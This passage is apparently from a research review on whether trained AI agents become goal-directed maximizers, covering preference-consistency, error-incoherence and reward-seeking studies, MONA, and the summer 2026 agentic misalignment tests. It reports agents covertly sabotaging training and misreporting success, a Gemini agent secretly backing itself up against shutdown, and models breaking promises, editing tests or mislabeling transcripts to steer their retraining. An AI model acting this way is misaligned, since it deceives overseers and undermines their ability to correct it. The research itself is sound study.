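The experiment used "ladders", each made up of seven versions of an outcome from *Utility Engineering*, ordered from least to most desirable with the original in the middle. A ladder about a generator might run from a poor-quality one to an excellent one. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the ladders, people revised some, and GPT-5.5 checked whether each step was an improvement. Of the 146 ladders, 100 passed.

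The researchers then compared every step of every ladder with 30 fixed statements, 20 times each, again swapping the order halfway. For each ladder and statement, this produces a curve of seven numbers, the share of trials in which the model chose each step. The curve passes if it never falls. Ajayi and colleagues give these two examples:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
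| Passes | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Fails | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

The second curve fails because the model chose step 5 slightly less often than step 4, although step 5 is better.

Each model produced 3,000 curves. Six models took the test both with and without reasoning, meaning that they either worked through the choice in writing first or answered at once. The table gives the percentage of curves that passed, and the percentage with a statistically significant trend across the seven steps:

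| Model | Passed, no reasoning | Passed, reasoning | Trend, no reasoning | Trend, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 | 86.1 | 76.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 | 82.3 | 70.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 | 77.2 | 66.3 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9 | 74.0 | 89.6 | 74.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 | 63.5 | 58.0 |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5 | 70.7 | 79.1 | 75.8 |

Reasoning raised the pass rate for every model except GLM-4.5. Size did not predict consistency. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning, and the small Llama-3.1-8B, at 60.0%, matched the full GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation, training a small model to imitate a larger one, may make preferences more consistent, but they did not test this.

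When the researchers asked the models to compare two steps of the same ladder directly, the models chose the better one between 91% and 99% of the time. Their inconsistency appeared when a third statement was involved. A model might prefer step 5 to step 4, step 4 to the third statement, and the third statement to step 5, the kind of cycle that a money pump exploits.

The test is strict because one small dip anywhere makes a whole curve fail. If each of the six steps up independently had a 95% chance of avoiding a dip, about 74% of curves (0.95^6) would pass. At 90% per step, only 53% would. This helps to reconcile the low pass rates with the good fits in other studies, since a model can fail on nearly half of its curves even when most of its single choices are predictable. For example, Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to the choices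 of GPT-5.4 Mini and correctly predicted 94.3% of held-out choices.

Ajayi and colleagues also measured the looser pattern. Most of the failing curves were very close to a curve that never falls. Knowing which step of the ladder was on offer also helped predict held-out choices for about 95% of ladders. The models were clearly responding to the improvements, but not reliably at every step.

In another respect, the test is lenient, because a flat curve passes, even if the model rejected all seven versions of an outcome. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate, but its average curves were notably flat and it had the smallest share of significant trends. It may have compared the topics and paid little attention to the details, for example by choosing any saved life over any generator. Reasoning also reduced the share of significant trends in all six models, so some of the improvement in pass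 rates may come from flatter curves.

Consistency also varied by subject. With reasoning on, the models passed 89% of curves about life and species but only 39% of those about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suspect that models reproduce disagreements among the people who wrote their training data. That is plausible, but the comparison rests on only four ladders for the first subject and three for the second.

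### Whether preferred outcomes motivate a model

An expected utility maximizer acts on its preferences, but a language model might not, even if its preferences are perfectly consistent. *Utility Engineering* tested this with open-ended questions, such as which painting from a particular museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility a little over 60% of the time. However, the models only had to state a choice, which takes no effort.

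Zhou and Ackerman first fitted utilities for seven models, using outcomes such as saving the lives of 1,000 people from a given country. They then gave the models four kinds of writing task: essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. They told each model that its entry was in a competition and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. For half of the entries, the model had ranked that outcome high, and for the other half it had ranked it low. Three other language models, which were not told what the sponsor had promised, then judged the entries in pairs.

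Entries written for preferred outcomes won 51.2% of the decided comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. But when the researchers told the models that the competition was important and that they had to perform well, their entries won 76.8% of the time against entries written without this encouragement.

Equally good work for high-ranked and low-ranked prizes would not prove much by itself, because if effort had no downside, a maximizer would do its best for any outcome it liked at all. But the models' response to encouragement shows that they were not doing their best. Offers to save 1,000 lives also produced no better writing than a competition with no stated prize.

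The models may not have believed in the sponsor, but they did react to some promises. When winning would fund something harmful, their entries won only 40.5% of comparisons with entries for which there was no prize. Developers train models to avoid helping with harm, so this may be a specific trained habit, but the models were still taking the stated consequences into account.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that a consistent ranking is not evidence of a goal that drives behavior. Their result is strong for these models and tasks because it is based on 8,400 pairs of entries, with no sign that larger differences in utility had more effect. It doesn't cover long agentic tasks, where a model chooses among many actions and a preference could affect the result without improving the writing.

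### Consistency in simulated jobs

Libert and colleagues tested decisions closer to an agent's ordinary work. They put nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, into three scripted jobs, each of which ended in a choice between acting and not acting:

- An agent monitoring a factory detects a chemical leak, but its instructions are to wait for legal review before intervening.
- A support agent has to decide whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer who has already declined it because of the cost.
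- An agent at a financial company has to decide whether to answer a customer's question about data directly or send a link to the privacy policy.

Both choices were defensible in each job, so the researchers scored only consistency. They worded each script in five ways without changing the facts, and varied the stakes across five levels, for example from a contained leak to one that would poison a nature reserve and a school. They ran each of the 25 combinations 100 times.

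Changing only the words sometimes reversed the decision. In the most extreme case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted 99 percentage points more often under one wording than under another with identical stakes. For eight of the nine models, the largest difference between wordings was more than 50 points. But when averaged over the five wordings, the models' responses to rising stakes moved steadily in one direction or hardly changed in 22 of the 27 combinations of model and job. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the upgrade in 96% of runs at the lowest price and 2% at the highest.

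Averages can therefore make a model look more consistent than its individual decisions are. *Utility Engineering* also fits its utilities to averages, taken over repeated answers and both orders of the options. An agent at work meets one wording at a time. If rephrasing can reverse its decision, it is unlikely to pursue one objective steadily across many tasks, because each task will be worded differently.

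Some consistent behavior was also undesirable. In further runs, the researchers added facts that settled the dilemma, such as a notice of errors in the company's internal documents and a customer's preference for reading the policy online. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often gave the information anyway. GPT-5.4 responded correctly every time in that job, although it had been erratic when the right choice was unclear.

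These were short scripts that ended in a single decision, and three jobs are a small sample. Libert and colleagues leave open whether each model has a stable policy that the wording obscures or has no underlying policy.

### Splitting errors into bias and variance

A machine that competently pursued the wrong goal would tend to go wrong in the same way every time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure how far current models' failures look like this. They gave each model the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

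error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by error, so it ranges from 0, when every attempt makes the same error, to 1, when the errors average out to zero.

Suppose the right answer is 1. Four models that answer in different ways would score as follows:

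| Answers | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0 or 1, equally often | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 1 nine times in ten, otherwise 0 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.9 |

Always answering 0.5 gives an error that is entirely bias. Answering 0 or 1 at random gives the same average answer, but half of its error is variance.

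Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), questions about safety-related attitudes, and SWE-bench, in which an agent uses tools to fix bugs in real software. They usually collected at least 30 attempts at each task. For SWE-bench, they recorded each attempt as a list of ones and zeros showing which automated tests the repaired software passed, so the arithmetic is the same as in the table. For multiple-choice questions, they used a related formula based on probabilities.

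Their most robust finding was that error-incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning, or with the number of actions an agent took. Harder questions need more reasoning, so difficulty could explain this. The researchers therefore split the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half. The longer half had clearly higher error-incoherence, although both halves were about equally accurate. This rules out differences in difficulty between questions as the explanation, but it doesn't establish that longer reasoning causes error-incoherence. Longer reasoning might cause it by making several answers look reasonable where a short argument would support only the obvious one, but a model whose reasoning has already gone wrong may also keep writing for longer.

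Within the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors of every kind, and on easy questions their remaining errors were more consistent. But on the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose slightly with size, though the trend was noisy.

The researchers also trained small networks to imitate an optimizer, a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning that they learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably. This experiment comes closest to testing whether a network can become a maximizer, but it used a toy problem in which the researchers supplied the correct moves.

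Averaging several attempts reduces variance without changing bias. In the table, a model that answers 0 or 1 equally often has an error-incoherence of 0.5. If it averaged ten independent answers each time, its variance would fall from 0.25 to 0.025 and its error-incoherence to 0.025 / 0.275, or about 0.09. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this pattern with o4-mini on science questions. An agent often can't use this method, because actions such as sending an email can't be averaged.

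### The dispute over the "hot mess"

Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. In a blog post about their paper, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

A forum post titled *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that the measure has little to do with coherence in the ordinary sense. It describes a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. This model is almost always right, yet its error-incoherence is nearly 1 because almost all of its small error is variance. A superhuman machine with a dangerous goal could have the same score. A rock's output never varies, so the rock is perfectly coherent by this measure.

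The table supports the objection. If a model answers 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, its squared bias is (1 − p)², its variance is p(1 − p), and the two add up to 1 − p. Its error-incoherence is therefore p, the share of attempts it gets right. On a single question of this type, a model that improves from 50% to 99% accuracy raises its error-incoherence from 0.5 to 0.99. A high score is therefore compatible with great competence. This doesn't by itself explain the result for reasoning length, since accuracy was lower on the questions that needed more reasoning.

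One reader of the post pointed out that randomness can also be the best strategy, as in rock-paper-scissors, where an unbeatable player chooses each move at random. The post adds that a model hiding its aims could look both harmless and incoherent while researchers measured it.

Another reader defended the research, arguing that a very capable machine with the wrong goal should fail consistently, because it would know the best way to pursue that goal and have little reason to vary its behavior. Finding mostly inconsistent failures is then some evidence against such a machine, though this reader called the evidence extremely weak. The argument is reasonable if the machine openly pursues its goal during the test, but not if answering science questions gives it no opportunity to do so.

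The researchers agreed with some of the criticism. They said the term "coherence" had caused much of the confusion, "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise, and some of their writing had overstated what the results imply for superintelligent systems. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence" instead, and the revised blog post calls the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence "inconsistent".

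The choice of tasks limits the conclusion at least as much as the wording does. Measuring bias requires knowing the right answer, so Hägele and colleagues used tasks with clear answers and reliable grading. They believe that the training objective in these tasks matched what people wanted. Where the two differ, they expect bias from the faulty objective to dominate as models improve. The *CoastRunners* boat that circled for points is a failure of that kind, and so is the attack on Hugging Face, which most of the agents on the message board joined. Hägele and colleagues conclude that work on faulty training objectives and reward-seeking should have higher priority.

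### Models these experiments have not covered

In the summer of 2025, Hägele and colleagues tested models that were then among the most advanced. Ajayi and colleagues tested models up to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Zhou and Ackerman left out the most advanced models because of cost. None of these experiments includes Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, which were the leading public models by the end of 2026.

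Newer models may well be more consistent. Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, point out that developers now train for consistency by rewarding models for behaving the same way when only an irrelevant part of the prompt changes. Long tasks also push models toward consistency, since an agent has to respond sensibly to one setback after another. But they also report that current models' personalities still drift over long sessions. Asking a model 20 times to choose between a kayak and a fall in poverty would not detect that drift, because each choice starts with an empty context.

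## Experiments on what training makes agents pursue

Tests of finished models don't show how future models will differ. Developers are using more and more reinforcement learning, which selects policies for the scores they earn. If this training gradually turned a policy into one that pursues high scores by any means, today's inconsistent agents would be a poor guide to later ones.

### The training objective

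In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in a series of steps and receives a reward, r, after each one. Training adjusts the agent's policy to raise

J = E[ r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + γ³ r₃ + … ]

where E means the average over everything that might happen, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a robot can take one point now or wait ten steps for two points. With γ at 0.9, the two points count as 2 × 0.9^10 = 0.70, so training favors taking one point now. With γ at 0.99 they count as 1.81, so training favors waiting.

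When developers train a language model, they often give it a single reward at the end of an attempt, for example if its code passes a set of tests. Every step of the attempt then gets credit for the final result.

J has the same form as expected utility, with the discounted total of rewards as the utility. Training uses J to compare policies, but the policy it selects may not contain anything that corresponds to J. A policy trained on a reward therefore need not have that reward as its goal. This holds even if all goals are well thought of in terms of reward maximization, which *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists among the field's implicit assumptions.

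In a well-known experiment that reproduced the problem of the maze with red doors, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a game level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead. Researchers still lack a principled way to predict such behavior from an agent's training history, so Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on more than 100 sequences of tasks and tested them in over 250 unfamiliar environments.

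### Turner's argument about reward

In 2022 the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that reward is the signal a learning algorithm uses to change an agent, not the trained agent's optimization target. He treated whether the agent also wants reward as a separate question.

GRPO, a common method for training language models, illustrates the argument. The model attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm compares the reward for each attempt with the group's average. If four attempts earn 1, 1, 0 and 0, the average is 0.5, so training makes the successful attempts more likely and the failures less likely. This strengthens whatever went on inside the model during the successful attempts. If the model succeeded by thinking about the task, training strengthens that thinking, and it strengthens thoughts about reward only if they occurred and helped.

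If all four attempts earn 0, nothing changes. An approach that the model never tries can't be strengthened directly, however much reward it would have earned. Turner compares this to someone who expects a drug to be powerfully reinforcing and avoids that reinforcement by refusing to try it. Some simple algorithms provably converge on the policy with the highest reward, but the proofs require the algorithm to keep updating its estimates for every state it could be in. A language model never encounters most of the situations it could be in.

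Critics have objected that humans are weak evidence about trained networks, because human brains may not work purely by reinforcement learning. But the GRPO example supports Turner's argument without the comparison to humans. Turner concludes only that we can't assume an agent will come to care about reward, though it might.

Training can strengthen traits that it doesn't reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows this in a very simple policy, a table of probabilities trained with GRPO. The reward depended only on the quality of each action, but the researchers gave some actions an extra trait correlated with quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. It couldn't spread if no action had it.

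The paper predicts these changes with the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form,

change in average trait = covariance of reward and trait / average reward

Suppose half of a model's answers are long. Long answers receive an average reward of 0.6 and short ones 0.4, because long answers happen to be more accurate. The covariance between reward and being long is 0.05, and the average reward is 0.5. If each kind of answer spreads in proportion to its reward, the share of long answers rises by 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1, from 50% to 60%. The model produces long answers more often even though the grader never considered length.

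### Learned optimizers

Hubinger and colleagues worried that a training process that searches for good policies might find one that does its own searching. They call such a policy a learned inner optimizer, or mesa-optimizer. Training could favor it because one search procedure can handle many situations that would otherwise each need a separate learned rule.

The inner optimizer's objective might be anything that led to good performance in training. Hubinger and colleagues also describe a worse case, deceptive alignment, in which the inner optimizer understands that it is in training and performs well so that training won't alter its objective. Once it no longer expects correction, it pursues that objective.

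Turner's argument and the theory of inner optimizers differ on how a trained policy works. On Turner's account, the policy may be a set of learned habits that involves no search, while an inner optimizer searches for ways to achieve an objective. Neither view implies that the policy must have reward as its goal. A learned optimizer with a broad, lasting objective would be much closer to a global maximizer than a set of habits would, so it matters whether networks learn to search.

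Some trained agents plan ahead, at least in games. Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In 2025, Thomas Bush and colleagues examined a network that had learned Sokoban by reinforcement learning, without any search program attached. They trained probes, which are simple formulas applied to the network's internal activity, to predict which way it would push each box. The probes recovered plans that the network formed and revised before it acted. When the researchers altered the internal activity that represented a plan, the agent's route changed.

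Chess provides similar evidence. In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues studied the network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modeled on AlphaZero, with its tree search switched off. In positions where the network identified a single best line of play, a probe of its internal activity predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. Altering that activity on the squares involved in later moves also had an unusually large effect on the network's current move.

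These networks look ahead even though nobody programmed a planner into them, so it is less safe to assume that a learned controller, such as a self-driving car's, only reacts. Learning to plan let them look further ahead when moving boxes or chess pieces, but it did not give them an objective outside those games.

### Reward-seeking during an OpenAI training run

Language models know much more about their own situation than a chess network does, including that developers train and grade them. A model might therefore learn to score well by working out what the grader rewards. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were behaving this way, but it wasn't possible to tell from their logs how training had produced the motive.

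A model that tries to please its grader is hard to tell apart from one that tries to do what its developers intend, because the grader usually rewards the intended behavior. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader. They mainly studied o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. They used checkpoints, copies saved at different points in training, from a run that aimed to increase the model's capabilities and included no safety training.

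The researchers trained the models on thousands of invented documents, such as style guides, news articles and meeting transcripts, that described what the grader and users preferred. In one set, the grader preferred one way of writing Python code and users preferred another. In a second set, these preferences were swapped. The documents never showed an AI acting on the preferences, so the models had no example to imitate. The researchers didn't simply state the grader's preferences in the prompt because capable models tend to treat such a prompt as a test. GPT-5.5, for example, treated one as a trap and chose the style that users preferred.

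Giving the two sides opposite preferences solved a problem that had spoiled earlier attempts, which described only one party's preferences. In those attempts, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership must want to obey EU law, and adopted the style.

Højmark and colleagues first checked the method on three models they had trained to please, respectively, the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right party. The exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four tests. They attribute this to the model's weak training.

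They then applied the method to four o3 checkpoints and measured coding style in 14 sets of tasks. As training went on, the models increasingly favored the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law, while their choices among those three changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that later checkpoints were just better at absorbing the documents in general, which would probably have widened the gaps among those three as well.

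Coding style is harmless, so the researchers also set honesty against finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, and then found that it couldn't complete its assignment without it. These are the shares of runs in which it broke the promise:

| What the documents taught the model | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing the task; the leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
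| The grader rewards honesty; the leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

In the early checkpoint, switching the documents raised the probability of a broken promise from 24% to 40%, which roughly doubled the odds. In the late checkpoint, the switch multiplied the odds by about 68. A second test, in which a model could falsify figures in regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

The late checkpoint's honesty depended largely on what it predicted the grader would favor, so a tester who saw only the 9% result, and not the 87%, would conclude that it was more honest than the early checkpoint.

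Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. Redwood Research supplied a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to pass coding tests by editing the test files. On short Python tasks, beliefs about the grader shifted the cheating model's style by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, the corresponding figures were 15 and 2. The invented documents didn't mention editing test files, so the models seem to have learned something broader than that one way of cheating.

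Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that its Claude Fable 5 model internally represented training environments that were easier to cheat in differently from those that were harder, and that its unspoken reasoning about graders increased during training. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behavior changed and its training reward fell.

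The o3 result comes from one run of one model family, on mostly short tasks, and fine-tuning on invented documents may change more than the intended beliefs. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports a failed replication on Olmo 3, an open model with public checkpoints from before and after its reinforcement learning. The replication was a project for a training course, and the runs differ in many ways, but it is still a reason not to assume that reinforcement learning automatically produces reward-seeking.

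A reward-seeker also isn't necessarily a global maximizer. Højmark and colleagues distinguish a model that pursues a good grade for its own sake from one that pursues it as a means, for example to avoid modification or gain influence later. The first may have no plans beyond the current task, but the second must have some other objective that outlasts the task. Their method can't distinguish the two, because both do what they predict the grader will reward.

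### Why varied training may favor reward-seeking

Turner's argument implies that reward-seeking will spread if thinking about reward helps a model earn it. The essay *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to explore when that happens.

*Physics of RL* divides a model's attempts into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that rely on task-specific skills. Each approach has a success rate that improves with practice, and whichever earns more reward becomes more common. In a single environment, reward-seeking can win if it starts out more successful or improves fast enough to overtake the task-specific skill. Training on many environments may also favor reward-seeking, because practicing it in one may help in all the others.

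As an example with invented numbers, suppose a developer can run 20,000 training attempts. Learning a task-specific habit takes 1,000 attempts in that task's environment, while learning the general approach "work out what the grader checks, then do that" takes 5,000 attempts, which can be spread over any environments.

| | Attempts per environment | Habits learned | Practice for the general approach |
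|---|---|---|---|
| 5 environments | 4,000 | All 5 | Up to 20,000 |
| 100 environments | 200 | None | Up to 20,000 |

A model trained in five environments can learn every habit and may not need the general approach. If there are 100 environments, it doesn't get enough practice to learn any of the habits, so it is more likely to end up using the general approach. In the essay's model, even a type of reasoning that is very rare at the start can become dominant if the training is varied enough.

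Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, generalizes this line of thought into a framework for measuring why traits spread during training. It likewise predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. The researchers used several training pipelines to check the framework's account of how traits spread.

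Reward-seeking is not the only strategy that works on almost every task. Readers of *Physics of RL* pointed out that arithmetic and abstract reasoning also carry over from one task to another, and nobody calls them reward-seeking. Working out what the user wants and doing it would carry over too. Varied training therefore favors general motives over narrow habits, but it doesn't determine which general motive a model learns. A model that studies the grader scores the same as one that tries to do what the user wants if the grader rewards exactly what the developers intend, and higher if the grader makes mistakes.

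Graders make mistakes, and models find them. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games with built-in loopholes, such as a chance to tamper with the reward or to grade one's own work. Models trained on these games often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to. So the best reason to expect more reward-seeking is that varied training is combined with faulty grading. Better grading would reduce reward-seeking even if training became more varied.

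*Physics of RL* makes several assumptions that could be wrong. It assumes that getting better at a task without thinking about reward doesn't help a model that does think about reward. It also ignores the computation that the extra reasoning takes. One reader argued that if a reward-seeker still needs every task-specific skill, training may remove the thoughts about reward because they use computation unnecessarily. The essay proposes testing these assumptions in small language models, where researchers can measure each quantity.

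### The summer 2026 tests

Models might also acquire motives other than seeking a good grade. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for agents that acted against their instructions for reasons of their own. The team, which included researchers from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, tested 14 models from six companies in simulated jobs, where another AI played the people and computer systems around the agent. They usually ran each model 20 times in the agent scenarios.

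In one scenario, the agent worked at an AI company on a project to remove another model's ability to describe its own inner states. According to the files it found, the agent had already objected that this would leave the other model unable to withdraw consent, and the project's leader had overruled it. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced the training data with zeros, so the job ran normally but changed nothing. It then reported that the job had succeeded, and admitted what it had done only when the leader asked direct questions.

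Across the 12 models tested in this scenario, agents interfered without authorization in about 40% of runs, most of it openly. Claude Opus 4.6 blocked or changed the work without permission in 13 runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 11 and GPT-5.5 in 7, but they told the team. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of its 20 runs and concealed it in 11. Kimi K2.6 concealed interference once, and the ten other models never did in 200 runs.

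In another scenario, an agent discovered that its company was about to publish a misleading safety result, and the company's leadership rejected its concerns. Agents sent confidential information outside the company in only 9 of 260 runs. However, one Claude Opus 4.5 agent whose own messages were blocked gave a hesitant employee evidence and helped her word a public question.

A third simulation came closer to the classic prediction about shutdown. A Gemini agent had instructions to comply gracefully if its operator shut it down. When the operator began winding down its work, the agent copied its memory files to a public site and asked readers to make further copies. When told to remove them, it deleted the visible request and made a secret backup. Lynch and colleagues report this as a single case rather than a rate.

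The scenarios were artificial, and the researchers had searched for situations that would produce bad behavior, often tuning the details to particular models. The rates therefore don't estimate how often agents misbehave in real use, and they can't be used to rank companies fairly. Even setting these problems aside, a model that never misbehaved in 20 runs of a scenario could have a true rate as high as 14% in that scenario.

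Models also sometimes mentioned that they might be in a test. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 12 of its 20 runs of the sabotage scenario. It sabotaged the work covertly in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, too small a difference to show whether suspicion mattered. Suspicion can also make harmful behavior less likely. In related work, suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representation of being tested raised its rate of blackmail in an older scenario from zero to about 7%.

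### Changing only the consequences

The clearest evidence that a model pursued something beyond its task came from a much simpler experiment. Lynch and colleagues showed models 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction to help with mass surveillance or with experiments meant to distress AI models. The model under test had to label each transcript "compliant" or "non-compliant", and the correct label was always "non-compliant".

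The prompt also explained how developers would use the labels. In the standard version, they would train future models not to behave like the transcripts labeled "non-compliant", so a correct label would help to remove the refusals. In the reversed version, they would train models away from "compliant" transcripts, so a correct label posed no such threat. The table gives the percentage of wrong labels:

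| Condition | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label discourages future refusals | 85.6 | 74.4 |
| Consequence reversed | 16.7 | 3.3 |
| As in the first row, with a stricter definition of compliance | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| As in the first row, with an option to decline | 4.4 | 16.7 |

The transcripts and correct answers were identical in the first two rows. Only the expected effect on future models changed, and most of the wrong labels disappeared. This kind of test distinguishes a goal-directed system from a thermostat. The models' written reasoning also suggests goal-directed behavior, since some of it includes open discussion of how a truthful label would affect later models.

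Some models had argued that a refusal counted as "compliant" because it complied with Anthropic's rules. The stricter definition helped partly by ruling out that argument. But many of Mythos Preview's answers under that definition were refusals to give any label, which Anthropic's guidelines permit. The wrong labels that models still gave when they could formally decline are harder to excuse.

Models from other companies gave far fewer wrong labels in the standard version, from 1.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 14.4% for Kimi K2.6. The researchers had chosen refusals that Claude models tend to treat as morally important, so other models might behave like Claude models if the transcripts involved different values.

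Reward-seeking doesn't explain these results well, because a model that cared only about its grade would normally label the transcripts correctly. Anthropic trains Claude on a written description of good values, and the mislabeling looks more like an attempt to protect some of those values. The experiment can't confirm that this training caused the mislabeling, because it didn't test versions of the models from before the training. But the results suggest that training can give a model preferences about what happens after its task ends.

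### Training a short horizon with MONA

If rewarding distant outcomes teaches agents to plan for them, developers could stop rewarding distant outcomes. Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a method for this in 2025, called MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval). Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action according to all the reward that follows it. MONA strengthens an action according to

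immediate reward + overseer's approval

The overseer, a person or another model, judges whether the action looks like a good step toward the longer goal. The agent gets no credit for the action's later effects. MONA thus keeps some foresight, which comes from the overseer.

In one of the researchers' experiments, a model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program, and was rewarded if the program passed those tests. Suppose, for illustration, that a program passes thorough tests 60% of the time and feeble ones 95% of the time. In ordinary training, the reward for writing the tests depends on the final result, so thorough tests earn an average of 0.60 and feeble ones 0.95, and the model learns to write feeble tests. Under MONA, the reward for writing the tests is only the overseer's approval. If the overseer gives thorough tests 0.8 and feeble ones 0.2, the model learns to write thorough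 tests.

In the experiment, ordinary training taught the model to write tests that were too easy, and MONA prevented this. A second experiment used a grid world in which an agent pushed boxes into a hole. A camera was supposed to stop the game after the first box, but the agent could block the camera's view and keep collecting rewards. The agent given ordinary training learned to do this, while the MONA agent pushed one box into the hole, as intended.

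MONA agents earned less measured reward in such cases because they didn't cheat. A more serious drawback is that MONA can reject a good plan whose first step the overseer doesn't understand. Suppose a strange-looking first step leads to success 90% of the time and a conventional one 70% of the time, but the overseer gives them approval scores of 0.3 and 0.7. Ordinary training can discover the better plan through its results, while MONA teaches the agent to take the conventional step. A Go program trained this way could not easily find strategies that surprised its overseer, and finding such strategies was much of what made AlphaZero valuable. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating that earns its reward within a single step.

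These experiments show that training over a short horizon can prevent strategies that bring benefits only later, but they don't prove that the resulting model has no long-term desires. In a discussion of *Behaviorist RL reward functions lead to scheming*, one participant expected that covert power-seeking would rarely be useful within the horizons of current training. The opposing worry was that a model trained for short-term results might acquire long-term desires by accident. The first participant agreed that this could happen and saw it as a reason to use MONA, but didn't think the outcome was likely enough to call the approach doomed.

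The mislabeling experiment gives that worry some support. Each label took only a single reply and no long plan, yet the models considered how the label would affect models that didn't exist yet, so keeping tasks short doesn't guarantee that a model's motives will be short-term.

### Which way training pushes

Current training probably pushes hardest toward a single objective. A model with a separate habit for each task has nothing like a single utility function. Training on varied tasks makes such habits less useful and makes general motives, such as satisfying the grader or the user, more useful. This process is incomplete. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the misbehavior of current models as "still somewhat incoherent", though increasingly centered on performing well in training and tests.

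Training also pushes agents toward longer planning horizons when developers reward the results of long tasks. Developers can choose to train differently, as MONA demonstrates, but its method reduces performance most on tasks where the agent knows better than its overseer. Those are also the tasks where developers have the most to gain from capable agents.

The effect on persistence is mixed. A reward-seeker has the same motive in every task, but its objective can reset each time. Such an agent would cheat to raise its score on the current task, but wouldn't give up any of that score to raise a later one. Training would push agents further toward pursuing goals across tasks if it rewarded results that depended on several tasks together, or if an agent came to treat high scores as a way to protect some other goal.

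Training a model for high scores does little by itself to extend its objective to the whole world. A coding grade depends only on the code and the tests, so a model can earn full marks without having goals beyond them. Training in values may do more, because concern about surveillance or the treatment of AI models applies far beyond any one task. The Claude models' wrong labels, which came from values many people would share, are an early sign of this.

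Training barely changes which actions are available to an agent. It can teach the agent to find an unexpected use for a tool, but developers and users still provide the tools.

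## Which threat models depend on global maximization

None of the deployed systems described so far is a global maximizer. How reassuring this is depends on the threat model, because only some threat models require a global maximizer. A threat model is a step-by-step account of how AI could cause serious harm.

### From instrumental convergence to takeover

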